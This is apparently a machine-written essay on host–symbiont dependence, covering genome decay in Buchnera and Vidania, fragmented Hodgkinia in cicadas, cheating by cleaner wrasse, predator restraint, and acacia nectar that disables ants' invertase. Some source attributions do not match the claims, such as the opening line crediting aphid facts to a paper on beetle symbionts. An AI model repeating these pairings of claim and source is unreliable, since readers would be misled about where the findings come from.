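*Wolbachia* can outlast any one host species by moving to another, but *Buchnera*, the bacterium that aphids inherit, does not move between species. According to *Repeated horizontal acquisition of lagriamide-producing symbionts in Lagriinae beetles*, aphids have passed it from mother to offspring for at least 200 million years, and the two have evolved strictly in step. In that time *Buchnera* has lost most of its genes and all ability to live alone.

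Aphids drink phloem sap, the fluid that carries sugar around a plant. The sap contains too little of the essential amino acids, which animals need to build proteins but cannot make. The bacterium *Buchnera* makes them, along with some vitamins, and nearly all aphids depend on it, as Lu, Zou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Twenty-nine newly sequenced genomes and a comprehensive genome dataset*. The bacteria live only in special cells in the aphid's abdomen called bacteriocytes.

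### How the genes disappear

An aphid mother passes about 1,800 *Buchnera* cells to each egg, but changes in the bacteria's genetic variants from one generation to the next suggest an effective population size of only 10 to 20. This is the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same effect. Mirchandani, Pepper-Tunick and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Ultra-accurate sequencing reveals an extreme transmission bottleneck in a deep-sea clam symbiosis* that the clam's inherited bacteria pass through a similar bottleneck of about eight genomes per generation, although a related clam puts about 400 bacterial cells on each egg. The estimate is rough because it comes from 20 rare variants in a single clam, but the top of its range is only 17.

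Numbers this small weaken selection. The chance that a new mutation takes over a population of K cells is

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2sK))

where s is the mutation's advantage, which is negative if the mutation is harmful. Suppose a mutation makes a bacterium 1 per cent less fit, so that s is −0.01. In a population of 1,800, it has practically no chance of taking over. In a population of 10, its chance is 9.1 per cent, while a mutation with no effect at all has a chance of 10 per cent. Selection among the bacteria in one insect therefore does almost nothing to stop slightly harmful mutations. Selection among insects still removes the worst ones, because an aphid with badly damaged bacteria leaves fewer young.

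Many bacteria can repair such damage by taking up an intact copy of a gene from another cell. *Buchnera* meets almost only near-copies of itself, and it has lost *recA*, a gene that bacteria use to exchange and repair DNA, according to *Reductive Evolution in Bacteria* (2001). Once every bacterium in an aphid lineage carries the same harmful mutation, the lineage has no intact copy of that gene left. Biologists call this one-way buildup of mutations Muller's ratchet. The clam's bacterium has a genome of about 1.2 million base pairs (the units of DNA), much larger than those of insect symbionts of similar age. Mirchandani and colleagues think it has stayed large because the bacteria occasionally move between clams and exchange genes. If so, a narrow bottleneck does the most damage when the bacteria are also isolated.

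Mutations in these bacteria delete DNA more often than they add it, so a gene that no longer works eventually disappears. This bias would explain why the genomes are small even if small size is no advantage, and *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* describes that explanation as prominent and widely accepted. Selection still has some influence, as *Testing the Domino Theory of Gene Loss in Buchnera aphidicola* points out. Genes work together, so losing one can make its partners useless, and losing them then does no further harm.

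A gene also becomes dispensable when something else does its job. The *Buchnera* of one aphid, *Uroleucon ambrosiae*, has lost genes for making ornithine, which bacteria turn into the amino acid arginine. *Sequence Conservation and Functional Constraint on Intergenic Spacers in Reduced Genomes* offers two possible reasons. The aphid may get enough arginine from its diet, since arginine makes up 25 per cent of the free amino acids in the sap of one of its food plants, or one of the aphid's own enzymes may have taken over the work. The same *Buchnera* has lost genes for making the vitamin pantothenate, perhaps because a second bacterium in the aphid supplies it. *Buchnera* has no genes for making phospholipids, the main material of its membranes, so it must use the aphid's enzymes or lipids to build them.

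### How small a genome can get

*Escherichia coli*, a relative of *Buchnera* that can live on its own, has a genome of about 4.6 million base pairs. The 90 *Buchnera* genomes that Lu and colleagues compared have between 395,344 and 671,355. Researchers designed the smallest genome known to let a bacterium grow by itself in a rich medium, which has 531,000 base pairs. The average *Buchnera* genome happens to be the same size, but *Buchnera* cannot grow alone because it has kept the genes that feed the aphid and lost others that it would need outside the aphid.

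| Genome | Thousands of base pairs | Can the bacterium grow alone? |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | About 4,600 | Yes |
| Clam symbiont | About 1,200 | No |
| Smallest artificial genome | 531 | Yes, in a rich medium |
| *Buchnera* | 395–671 | No |
| *Sulcia* in planthoppers | 138–180 | No |
| *Vidania* in planthoppers | 50–137 | No |

The smallest genomes in the table come from planthoppers, sap-feeding insects that originated about 263 million years ago. Their ancestor carried two inherited bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Vidania*, which together made the ten essential amino acids with some help from the insect's own genes. Michalik, Franco and colleagues surveyed 149 planthopper species in *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* (2026) and found two *Vidania* strains with genomes of 50,141 and 52,460 base pairs. These are the smallest known bacterial genomes, not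 counting those of mitochondria and chloroplasts, which descend from bacteria.

The two strains have 68 and 62 protein-coding genes with known functions. More than half of these make parts of ribosomes, the machines that build proteins. Most of the rest copy or read DNA, help to make proteins, or make phenylalanine, the only essential amino acid that either strain can still produce. Their common ancestor had a genome about three times as large and could make seven essential amino acids. The strains have evolved separately since their planthopper hosts split about 263 million years ago, but they have kept nearly the same genes. Michalik and colleagues take this as a sign that *Vidania* may be near the limit of what it can lose.

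Insects make tyrosine from phenylalanine and use it to harden and darken their outer covering, which may be why the pathway for making phenylalanine has outlasted the others. The only *Vidania* in the survey that cannot make phenylalanine lives in a cave-dwelling planthopper. Michalik and colleagues suspect that a hard, dark covering matters less in caves, but they did not test this.

Gene loss was also very uneven, and some genomes had lost less than 5 per cent of the ancestral genes. In four of the five lineages where *Vidania* lost the most, *Sulcia* had disappeared. Much of the old partnership had probably become unnecessary because of other bacteria or a change of diet, since immature planthoppers in some of these groups eat fungi.

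In the planthopper with the smallest *Vidania* genome, the likely replacement is a bacterium called *Tokpelaia*. Ma, Michalik and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers*, found that it has complete pathways for only three essential amino acids. *Vidania* supplies a fourth, phenylalanine, and the insect must get the other six from its food, its own genes or microbes that the survey missed. Another planthopper has a *Tokpelaia* whose genome has shrunk to 158,000 base pairs and contains no genes for making essential amino acids. The only possible contributions Ma and colleagues could identify were a vitamin gene and a few genes for assembling iron-sulphur clusters.

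### A symbiont that split into pieces

In some cicada species, the inherited bacterium *Hodgkinia* has split from one lineage into several, each in its own cells and with only some of the original genes. A *Hodgkinia* cell that has lost a gene can survive as long as others in the same cicada still have it. But once different lineages have lost different genes, the cicada needs all of the lineages. Some cicadas have a single lineage, species of *Tettigades* have between one and six, and the periodical cicadas, *Magicicada*, may have dozens.

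Every egg must then receive every lineage, even though some are scarce. Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas*, simulated a cicada with six lineages, the most common 69 times as abundant as the rarest. The mother had to pass more than 500 cells to each egg to ensure that it got at least one of each lineage. A cicada with about 30 lineages needed four to five times as many.

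Campbell and colleagues then estimated the numbers in real eggs, using five or six eggs from each of four species. Each egg received about 4,900 *Hodgkinia* cells on average in one species with a single lineage, and about 30,000 in a periodical cicada. *Sulcia*, which has not split into separate lineages, varied only about twofold in number among the species and was least numerous in the periodical cicada, so the mothers seem to be compensating for the splitting in particular. Every egg tested contained all the lineages they could track. They suggest that the extra bacteria are one of the main burdens of the splitting on the cicada, though they did not measure the effect on its fitness.

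Some *Hodgkinia* genes now exist in only a small fraction of the cells, and *No Transcriptional Compensation for Extreme Gene Dosage Imbalance in Fragmented Bacterial Endosymbionts* found that the bacteria themselves do not compensate by transcribing the scarce genes more.

### What the host controls

Legumes control rhizobia by favouring some nodules over others, but an aphid has little to choose between because its *Buchnera* are nearly identical. Insects control where their inherited bacteria live and how many there are. *The symbiont side of symbiosis* (Garcia and Gerardo, 2014) describes how tsetse flies limit their bacteria with antimicrobial peptides, small proteins made in the cells that house the bacteria. Carpenter ants reduce their bacterial populations during development by adjusting an immune response.

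Hosts probably also supply proteins that the bacteria can no longer make. *E. coli* uses more than 30 genes to copy its DNA, while *Vidania* strains have between two and eight of them and lack genes that start the copying. The two smallest *Vidania* genomes also have no genes for the enzymes that attach amino acids to the molecules that carry them to the ribosome. *Vidania* cannot make proteins without these enzymes. Michalik and colleagues infer that the planthopper supplies them, since they saw no other bacteria nearby that might, but they did not observe the enzymes entering the bacteria.

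*Vidania* may need the planthopper's proteins to copy its DNA. If so, the planthopper may influence when *Vidania* can reproduce, and even a mutant that could otherwise outgrow its neighbours would still need those proteins. A pea can starve a nodule, but the rhizobia in it still have their own machinery for dividing.

### Genes that moved to the nucleus

Mitochondria went through a similar reduction much earlier. The proteins that copy their DNA and many of those that build their proteins now come from genes in the cell's nucleus, some of which moved there from the mitochondria. The cell makes these proteins and the mitochondria import them. The most reduced mitochondrial genomes known contain only two genes for proteins and two for ribosomal RNA.

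One definition of an organelle, given in *Endosymbiosis* (2022), is a former symbiont that needs proteins from its host for some functions besides nutrition. If planthoppers supply the missing proteins, the smallest *Vidania* would come close to meeting this definition. But nobody has shown that *Vidania*'s genes moved to the planthopper's nucleus. The planthopper could instead be supplying proteins that it already made for its mitochondria, or proteins from genes that it duplicated or acquired from other microbes.

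A gene's location affects which mutations can spread. A mutation in mitochondrial DNA can spread by outgrowing other copies or by making a plant's pollen sterile. Once the gene moves to the nucleus, both parents pass it on and it gains nothing from either effect, which removes a source of conflict. It can also exchange DNA with other copies, which protects it from Muller's ratchet, the irreversible buildup of harmful mutations. But the move leaves the mitochondrion unable to reproduce without the cell. The cell is equally dependent on the mitochondrion, because it has lost its own way of releasing energy from food with oxygen.

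### Whether the symbiont benefits

Keeling and McCutcheon (2017), in *Endosymbiosis*, question the assumption that partnerships like these, including those that produced organelles, are mutualisms. Garcia and Gerardo explain that the assumption has survived because biologists routinely compare hosts with and without their symbionts but rarely compare symbionts with and without their hosts. Several symbionts, including the algae in corals and lichens, can grow more slowly inside a host than outside. They suggest that symbionts not shown to benefit may be more like prisoners or farmed crops than equal partners. Even an increase in numbers might not help these symbionts. Ranching increases the number of cattle, but most die before they breed.

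This is easier to test on a symbiont that can still live alone. *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled organism found in fresh water, keeps green algae inside its cell. The algae give it products of photosynthesis and receive nitrogen. Each partner can grow without the other, so biologists can measure what the partnership does for both. *Can a Symbiont (Also) Be Food?* cites these algae as an example of exploitation because they have lower fitness inside their host than alone.

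How far this result applies in nature depends on whether "alone" means in a laboratory flask, which has no predators or competitors, or in a pond, which has plenty. Garcia and Gerardo describe an experiment with the luminous bacteria of bobtail squid. The strains most common in squid grew as well as rare ones in squid and in filtered seawater, but declined in unfiltered seawater, probably because other organisms ate or outcompeted them. The squid was a refuge for these strains. The *Paramecium* result therefore shows that the host keeps its algae below what they could achieve in good conditions, but not that they would do better alone in a pond.

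Some symbionts that hosts pick up from their surroundings clearly benefit. *Leaffooted bugs enrich local soil with their horizontally acquired symbiont* reports that the bugs' bacterium is more abundant in soil where the insects are present. No similar test is possible for *Buchnera*, because it does not live outside aphids.

The best argument that *Buchnera* has done well from the partnership is the success of its hosts. *Ecological Mercenaries* credits inherited bacteria with repeatedly allowing insects to colonise poor diets, such as sap and blood, and to diversify on them. Aphids diversified rapidly after they acquired *Buchnera*, and each new aphid species carried the bacterium with it. Few bacterial lineages have probably had such a dependable home for so long. But this is a measure of the lineage's success, and most individual *Buchnera* cells die with the aphid they live in, as most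 ranched cattle die without calves.

The three outcomes for a weaker partner therefore do not always occur together. *Buchnera*'s lineage has persisted but lost its autonomy, and whether it does better than it would have done alone is unknown. Even a bacterium that its host once needed can be lost. Michalik and colleagues detected *Vidania* in 87 of the 149 planthopper species, although the common ancestor of all of them carried it.

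Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, ask which partner should end up exploiting the other when neither can live alone. In their model, a symbiont mutation that helps the host raises the host's fitness by α and lowers the symbiont's by β when it competes with others in the same host. With N hosts, K symbionts in each and strict inheritance, symbionts evolve to help if

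Nα > Kβ

When each host has 1,000 symbionts and a mutation helps the host as much as it harms the symbiont (α = β), helping can evolve only if there are more than 1,000 hosts. If the symbiont's loss is ten times the host's gain, there must be more than 10,000. With fewer hosts, the symbionts evolve to exploit them. If every host also takes in one symbiont from elsewhere in each generation, helping can evolve only if the host's gain (α) is more than twice the symbiont's loss (β), however many hosts there are.

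Strict inheritance in a large host population therefore favours symbionts that help the host to their own detriment, which Lynch and colleagues call evolutionary enslavement. They think this requires an unusual combination of conditions. In their simulations, each partner more often evolved to exploit the other, and the host ended up no better off than before. They also doubt that mitochondria gave early complex cells the large energy gain that many biologists assume, partly because many features of those cells now seem to predate mitochondria.

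The model assumes that any mutation that benefits one partner harms the other, so it excludes exchanges of surpluses that might benefit both. The host in the model also has no way to favour one symbiont over another. The model defines a symbiont as exploited if it multiplies more slowly than it could inside its host. A *Buchnera* lineage could be exploited in this sense and still leave more descendants, because its aphids do well.

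### The cost to the host

The symbiont's decay also harms the host, because the host cannot easily leave a partner that makes its food. Biologists call this the evolutionary rabbit hole, a path easier to enter than to leave. In one example from *Extended genomes*, accumulated mutations have made *Buchnera*'s proteins very sensitive to heat, so aphids may be unable to live in some places that would otherwise suit them.

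Selection on hosts slows the decay, because insects whose bacteria lose an essential gene die or leave few young. This is probably why many of these genomes have changed little over very long periods. This protection weakens when the host has another source of what the bacteria supply, and the remaining genes then decay faster. The planthoppers with the smallest *Vidania* genomes seem to have reached this stage. In some adults, Michalik and colleagues saw signs of degeneration in the cells that house the bacteria.

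They describe several ways this could end. The bacterium's genome may stabilize at a smaller size, as the genomes of animal mitochondria have. The host may change its diet and no longer need the bacterium, as may have happened in some leafhoppers that switched from sap to the contents of leaf cells. The host may also acquire a new symbiont, which would probably start to decay too. Or the decay may continue until the host lineage dies out along with the bacterium. Michalik and colleagues think the periodical cicadas, whose *Hodgkinia* is fragmented, may illustrate this danger.

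## Why predatory fish do not eat cleaner fish

An aphid can never leave its *Buchnera*, but a reef fish can swim away from a cleaner fish, and a large one could swallow the cleaner. The best-studied cleaner, the wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus*, lives on Indo-Pacific reefs and keeps a small territory called a cleaning station, where other fish, known as clients, come to have their parasites removed. It inspects about 2,300 clients a day and eats about 1,200 parasites, according to counts cited in *Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus on Coral Reef Fish Communities* (Waldie et al., 2011). Some clients return as often as 144 times a day.

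The cleaner and its client have different interests in what the cleaner eats. The cleaner mainly eats gnathiids, small parasitic crustaceans, but it prefers the mucus that protects a parrotfish's skin, as Grutter and Bshary found in *Cleaner fish, Labroides dimidiatus, diet preferences for different types of mucus*. Cleaners offered a choice of foods on plates ate gnathiids only slightly more often than boiled flour glue. Eating mucus is cheating, because it leaves the client worse off than if it had stayed away. Clients often jolt when a cleaner bites them, so divers can estimate the amount of cheating by counting jolts.

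Cleaners are more tempted to cheat some clients than others. The cleaners Grutter and Bshary studied preferred parrotfish mucus to snapper mucus, and cleaners also prefer some parasites, such as certain flatworms, to gnathiids. Most clients eat algae or plankton and could not harm a cleaner, yet they usually get a useful service.

### A victim that can leave

Johnstone and Bshary (2002), in *From parasitism to mutualism*, modelled an encounter in which only one partner can cheat. They found that selection can favour milder exploitation if the victim has enough control over how long the encounter lasts. In the version of the model that they set out in *Mutualism, market effects and partner control* (2008), honest cleaning for a time t gives each partner a benefit of

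b(t) = 1 − e^(−t/k)

The benefit rises quickly at first and then levels off as the parasites run out. It levels off more slowly when k is larger, perhaps because the client has more parasites. The cleaner can also bite live tissue at a rate x, which harms the client by xt and benefits the cleaner by c·xt, so c measures the temptation to cheat.

If a client considers only the present encounter, it should leave when another moment of cleaning would help it less than another moment of biting would harm it. When k is 1, this happens at t = ln(1/x). The table shows the results when c is also 1.

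| Bite rate (x) | Client leaves after | Cleaner's gain | Client's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reason to leave | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.135 | 2.0 | 1.14 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cleaner that bites at a rate of 0.5 gets less than an honest one, because the client leaves early. A cleaner does best at a rate of about 0.135. At that rate, the client loses two fifths of the benefit an honest cleaner would have given it, but is still better off than with no cleaning. If the temptation c doubles, the best bite rate rises to 0.22 and the client's gain falls to 0.44. If k doubles, the best bite rate halves and the encounter lasts twice as long, so a client with many parasites should be bitten at a lower rate.

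Johnstone and Bshary's 2008 paper adds the search for new partners. A client with other cleaners nearby should leave as soon as it could do better elsewhere, even if staying still brings some benefit. If it can expect to gain 0.2 per unit of time on average, then at a bite rate of 0.135 it should leave after 1.1 units instead of 2. Cleaners lose more from these early departures when clients are hard to replace. When clients were scarce in the model and the temptation to bite was low, cleaners did best by not biting at all.

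When clients were plentiful, cleaners bit more and clients tolerated more biting. Cleaners sometimes bit even when c was zero and a bite gave them nothing in itself, because biting drove off a client whose parasites were running out and made room for a fresh one.

The protection also depends on the client being able to leave. In Johnstone and Bshary's model, the cleaner could prolong the encounter, for instance by chasing a departing client. As the cleaner's control grew, clients ended up worse off than if they had never come, and with still more control nothing in the model limited the exploitation. This switch from mutualism to parasitism happened without any change in what each partner had to offer, and it came earlier when clients were common and the temptation to exploit them was strong.

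### Leaving, chasing and switching

Bshary and Bronstein report that clients that cannot kill a cleaner often end an inspection after it cheats by biting them. Those that range widely may also switch to another station for their next inspection.

Clients that cannot switch to another cleaner chase the one that bit them, and it gives them particularly good service on their next visit. The chase takes time and energy, and the client gains nothing until that visit. This makes chasing one of the clearest cases of punishment in any mutualism, whereas a legume that cuts off a poor nodule may only be saving carbon. In *Region specific changes in nonapeptide levels during client fish interactions*, surgeonfish that jolted more often also chased cleaners more often, with a correlation of 0.88 across ten fish.

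Cleaners also cheat less when other clients are watching. Fish waiting their turn usually invite inspection if the current client is treated well and stay away if it is cheated. They need not intend to punish the cleaner, since they are only avoiding poor service.

In experiments on captive cleaners, both aggression and the removal of food made them eat more of the food they liked less. Gingins, Werminghausen and colleagues then tested the model's claim that the effect of leaving depends on temptation, in *Power and temptation cause shifts between exploitation and cooperation in a cleaner wrasse mutualism* (2013). The threat of an early end to feeding made cleaner wrasse eat against a weak preference. When the preference was strong and the threat weak, they ate what they liked, which on a reef would mean mucus. *Halichoeres melanurus*, a wrasse that does not clean, did not adjust under the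 same conditions. Gingins and colleagues attribute the cleaners' better performance to cognitive adaptations. According to Discover's *Cheater Cheater Mucus Eater*, temptation had a larger effect than the threat of an early end.

*The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (2025) also reports that well-fed cleaners gave live clients better service, but only when temptation was low. A threat that stops a cleaner from cheating a snapper may therefore not stop it from cheating a more tempting client, such as a parrotfish.

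How often a cleaner cheats also depends on how likely it is to meet the same client again. The wrasse *Labroides bicolor* roams over large areas, so its clients cannot easily choose or avoid it. According to *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (2026), it cheats more often than *L. dimidiatus*, but it cheats less in the core of its range than elsewhere, because there it is more likely to meet the same client again soon.

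### Whether cleaners cheat predators less

When a cleaner bites a parrotfish and the parrotfish leaves, the cleaner loses part of one inspection. A bitten grouper could eat the cleaner, which would then lose every inspection it had left. A cleaner with 100 days to live has about 230,000 inspections ahead of it, so even a 1 in 100,000 chance of being eaten after a bite would mean an average loss of more than two inspections, which is probably more than a mouthful of mucus is worth. For this reason, Bshary and Bronstein think predators do not need to punish cleaners. A cleaner that cheated would become worth more to the predator as a meal than as a cleaner, and they think this risk is enough to stop it from cheating.

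*L. dimidiatus* behaves as this argument predicts. *Face Your Fears* (Soares, Bshary and colleagues, 2012) describes it as unconditionally honest towards predators, but reports that the sharknose goby, a Caribbean cleaner, behaves differently. The study covered 71 cleaning stations off Barbados, each watched for half an hour, and recorded visits by 20 harmless and 8 predatory species. The gobies spent longer on the predators, but predators jolted about as often as harmless clients.

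The difference may come from diet. Caribbean gobies prefer parasites to mucus, so they have less reason to cheat any client, and may take scales and tissue only when parasites are scarce. Their behavior also suggests that predators tolerate some cheating, because if a predator ate any cleaner that bit it once, gobies should be much more careful with a moray eel than with a parrotfish.

Gobies approach predators even though they seem to sense the danger. Soares and colleagues placed seven captive gobies, one at a time, where they could see a predator, a harmless client or an empty tank. The gobies released more of the stress hormone cortisol near a predator than near an empty tank, while a harmless client made no difference. They also moved towards predators sooner. The results are preliminary because the study used only one fish from each of the four client species, and the gobies could see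 the clients but not clean them.

Soares and colleagues suggest that cleaners may shorten the stress by approaching predators quickly and starting to clean. This may also make the predator leave sooner, so that other clients can return to the station. Cleaners also take some precautions, such as mostly inspecting the tails and fins of dangerous clients, although some enter their mouths.

### When sparing a cleaner pays

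In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism*, Trivers (1971) used cleaning as one of three examples of how selection can work against partners that fail to return a benefit. He proposed that a predator gains more from having its parasites removed repeatedly than from eating the cleaner once.

Suppose a predator has just been cleaned. Eating the cleaner now is worth e. If the predator spares it, there is a chance w of another visit, which is worth b. The chance of a second further visit is w², and so on, so the expected value of the visits to come is

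bw + bw² + bw³ + … = bw / (1 − w)

Restraint pays when

bw / (1 − w) > e

Suppose eating the cleaner is worth as much to the predator as 20 cleanings. If each visit has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, future visits are worth 9 cleanings, and the predator should eat the cleaner. At 99 per cent they are worth 99, and the predator should spare it. The two options are equal when the chance of another visit, w, is e/(b + e), where e is the value of the meal and b is the value of one cleaning. Here that is 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

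Cleaning stations help keep w high because clients know where to find the cleaner. The condition is harder to satisfy for a hungry predator, which gains more from the meal and may not live to be cleaned again. The roving *L. bicolor* should be at greater risk than *L. dimidiatus*, because a predator is less likely to meet the same individual again. Comparing how often predators eat the two species would test this.

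Other predators also affect w. Suppose that a twentieth of a wrasse's 2,300 daily inspections, or 115, are of fish that could swallow it. If each of these inspections carried a 1 in 100 risk of being eaten, the wrasse would have less than a one-in-three chance of surviving the day. All its future cleanings together would then be worth less than half of one cleaning to a predator that visits once a day, so the predator would do better to eat it. A predator therefore benefits from sparing the wrasse only if nearly all the others spare it too. For the wrasse to have an even chance of surviving a year, its risk of being eaten must be no more than about 1 in 60,000 at each of these inspections.

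The value of b is uncertain. Parasites can slow a fish's growth, reduce its fertility and shorten its life, but Waldie and colleagues note that nobody before them had measured how much cleaning increases clients' body size. Because the wrasse stays in one place, they could study long-term changes in local fish communities. *Gene losses, parallel evolution and heightened expression confer adaptations to dedicated cleaning* (2023) cites experimental evidence that cleaner fish affect the number of fish and species on a reef.

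This makes it likely that clients do gain, but it does not give a value for b, the benefit to one predator of one more cleaning. The number of fish on a reef depends on where they choose to live as well as on how well they survive.

### When another cleaner is available

The formula assumes that eating a cleaner ends the predator's supply of cleaning. If others can take over, the predator loses much less. Let r be the share of the lost cleaning that they would replace. Restraint then pays when

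(1 − r) · bw / (1 − w) > e

If a predator has a 99 per cent chance of returning after each visit (w), and eating the cleaner is worth 20 cleanings, it should spare the cleaner only if others could replace less than about 80 per cent of what that cleaner offers in future (r). If others could replace 90 per cent, future visits to that cleaner would be worth 9.9 cleanings, less than the 20 from eating it.

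Pederson's cleaner shrimp in the Caribbean come close to this case. They live in groups of up to 12 and clean 28 predatory species, according to *Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson's cleaner shrimp (Ancylomenes pedersoni)*. If 12 shrimp share the work equally and the others do nothing extra after one is eaten, the predator loses a twelfth of its future cleaning, worth about 8 cleanings in this example. If the others make up the difference, it loses nothing. Either way, the predator gains by eating a shrimp if the meal is worth 20 cleanings. A shrimp is small, so the meal may be worth much less than that, but then the shrimp is safe more because it is a poor meal than because it is useful.

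A predator might still lose by eating one of many cleaners if the survivors refused to serve it. The survivors would need to recognise that individual, or at least avoid its species for a while. Fish that see a cleaner cheat do avoid it, so bystanders on a reef can respond this way. Cleaner gobies, however, approach predators sooner than harmless clients, even though predators raise the gobies' stress hormones.

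A species can therefore be very valuable to predators as a group even if none of its members is safe from them. Eating one wrasse harms every other client of that station, but only the predator's own loss affects how selection shapes its behaviour.

### Other reasons for restraint

Cleaners may be poor meals. The sharknose goby is at most 3.5 centimetres long, so a large grouper might gain little from eating one. But cleaners are edible. Soares and colleagues report that captive predators have eaten cleaning gobies, that fish have been seen eating cleaners away from cleaning stations, and that several cleaner species have been found in the stomachs of predators that could have been their clients. Nobody had recorded a predator eating a cleaner while being cleaned.

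Cleaners seem to be safer while cleaning than elsewhere, which suggests that the situation matters as well as their small size. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the records do not include how many opportunities predators had to eat cleaners in each place. Stomach contents also cannot show what a cleaner was doing when it was caught. The two explanations can both be true, since a low value of e would make it easier to explain restraint by future cleaning.

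Predators may also recognise cleaners by their colours and movements. In 2009, Karen Cheney and colleagues reported that cleaner fish are more likely than other reef fish to be blue, and that blue in the cleaner's pattern attracted more clients to cleaning stations. Clients probably learn some of these signals or evolve responses to local ones. In *Region specific changes*, Indo-Pacific surgeonfish avoided Caribbean gobies but interacted with the cleaner wrasse from their own ocean.

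These results concern which fish clients visit for cleaning, not whether a predator about to strike stops when it sees blue. A mimic of the wrasse, the blenny *Aspidontus taeniatus*, could provide evidence on whether the cleaner's appearance deters predators. The blenny bites pieces out of other fishes' fins, but *Who Resembles Whom* notes that in some places it may eat few fins and live mostly on other food, including fish eggs and the gills of tubeworms. Where it rarely bites fish, looking like a cleaner would do little to help it approach victims but might still deter predators. If researchers found that predators attack the blenny less than similar fish that do not resemble the wrasse, that would be good evidence that the wrasse's appearance protects the wrasse.

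Future cleaning could give predators a reason to spare cleaner fish. Recognition alone does not explain why they spare them, because a predator could use the same colours to find an easy meal.

A cleaner's touch may make a predator less likely to attack. Cleaner wrasse often brush clients with their fins. Alexandra Grutter reported in 2004 that they did this more to hungry predators than to well-fed ones, and interpreted it as a way to avoid conflict. Soares and colleagues later found that surgeonfish touched by a moving model of a cleaner had lower cortisol than those given a stationary model.

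Together these findings suggest that cleaners touch the clients most likely to eat them and that touch can calm a fish. They do not show that touch stops predators from eating cleaners, because surgeonfish do not eat cleaners and a calm predator may still be hungry. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the amount of touching and counts the attacks. Cleaners may also use touch to soothe clients that they bite, which would explain why clients in *Region specific changes* that were touched less tended to jolt more and chase cleaners more.

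The last possibility is that predators have an evolved inhibition against eating cleaners, present even in those that have never been cleaned. It could protect a cleaner whose death would do the predator very little harm. A grouper with this inhibition would spare a shrimp that was one of twelve, just as it would spare the only wrasse on its reef, because it does not work out the value of each cleaner. Some captive gobies were eaten, so any inhibition is not absolute. It may depend on signals that a tank disrupts, or may weaken when a predator is hungry.

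An inhibition would still have to evolve, and selection favours it if predators that hold back leave more offspring than those that do not, averaged over all the cleaners their species meets. The condition bw / (1 − w) > e therefore still applies, but to the average cleaner. If parasites became rare or other cleaners became common, predators would lose less by eating one, and selection would gradually weaken the inhibition, though cleaners could remain safe for many generations.

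## How acacias make their ants dependent

An acacia cannot leave its ants the way a reef fish can leave a cleaner that serves it poorly, but some acacias in Mexico and Central America make their ants dependent on them. Their nectar disables an enzyme that ants need to digest ordinary sugar, so the ants cannot easily live on other food.

### What the partners exchange

Bull-horn acacias have large hollow thorns and host ants of the genus *Pseudomyrmex*. *A Specialist Herbivore Uses Chemical Camouflage to Overcome the Defenses* describes the exchange between one pair of species. The ants nest in the thorns, drink extrafloral nectar from glands outside the flowers, and feed their larvae Beltian bodies, which are nutrient-rich structures that grow on the leaves. The workers swarm out to bite and sting almost anything that touches the tree, and they clear away plants that crowd it.

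The ants ignore at least one herbivore, the sap-feeding bug *Piezogaster reclusus*, which damages the young leaves of occupied trees. Even so, most plants that house ants in this way lose a lot of foliage without a colony to defend them. Whistling-thorn acacias in Kenya have a similar partnership with other ants. Douglas Kamaru and colleagues reported in 2024 that elephants browsed and broke these trees five to seven times as often where an invasive ant had killed the resident ants.

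Young queens fly off to found colonies on other trees, and acacia seeds germinate without ants. Neither partner therefore gains from the other's offspring, so inheritance cannot align their interests. They share an interest only while they live together, because a well-defended tree grows more food and thorns for the ants.

### Dependence that one partner produces

*Buchnera* became dependent on aphids by losing genes, without the aphids having to do anything. One partner can also make the other dependent by removing an ability it would otherwise have. Bull-horn acacias do this to every new generation of their worker ants, which inherit a working enzyme but lose the use of it as adults.

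The two kinds of dependence differ in how easily they can be undone. If acacias stopped disabling the enzyme, the next workers to emerge should be able to digest ordinary sugar, whereas *Buchnera* cannot recover genes it has lost. But the first kind can turn into the second. If a whole population goes long enough without using an ability, selection stops maintaining the genes for it and they decay. This may have happened in the *Ostrinia* moths that can no longer produce daughters without *Wolbachia*.

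### How the nectar disables the enzyme

Plant sap and many nectars are rich in sucrose, or table sugar. Animals must use an enzyme called invertase to split sucrose into two smaller sugars, glucose and fructose, before they can use it.

Heil, Rattke and Boland (2005), in *Postsecretory Hydrolysis of Nectar Sucrose and Specialization in Ant/Plant Mutualism*, found that acacia nectar contains invertase, an enzyme that splits the sucrose after the glands have released it. The ants therefore drink nectar whose sucrose is already digested. Ants that do not live on acacias usually prefer sucrose and find this nectar unattractive, but the acacias' own ants preferred it, and the adult workers had almost no invertase activity in their guts.

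Martin Heil, who led the work, later found that the ants' larvae do have invertase. The species had kept the ability to make the enzyme, and something was shutting it down in adults. Until then, the adults' lack of invertase had looked like a familiar kind of specialisation, in which an animal that eats predigested food loses an enzyme it no longer needs.

Heil, Barajas-Barron and colleagues (2014), in *Partner manipulation stabilises a horizontally transmitted mutualism*, traced the shutdown to chitinase, one of the main proteins in the nectar. The process has four steps:

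1. A worker emerges from her pupa with working invertase.
2. Her first adult meal is normally acacia nectar, which contains chitinase as well as predigested sugar.
3. The chitinase inhibits the invertase in her gut.
4. She can no longer digest the sucrose in other foods, so she goes on drinking acacia nectar, which brings more chitinase.

Chitinase quickly inhibited invertase in gut liquid that contained no cells, so it could not have worked by switching off the ants' genes. It also inhibited invertase in gels that separate proteins while leaving them able to function. Heil and colleagues concluded that chitinase probably acts directly on invertase. The journalist Barthelemy (2013) described a feeding test in which newly emerged workers received either sucrose syrup or acacia nectar as their first meal. The workers given syrup kept their invertase, while those given nectar lost it.

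The test-tube results show that a chitinase can inhibit an invertase, but not how. According to Yong (2013), in *Trees Trap Ants Into Sweet Servitude*, every biochemist Heil consulted told him that there was no known way for this to happen.

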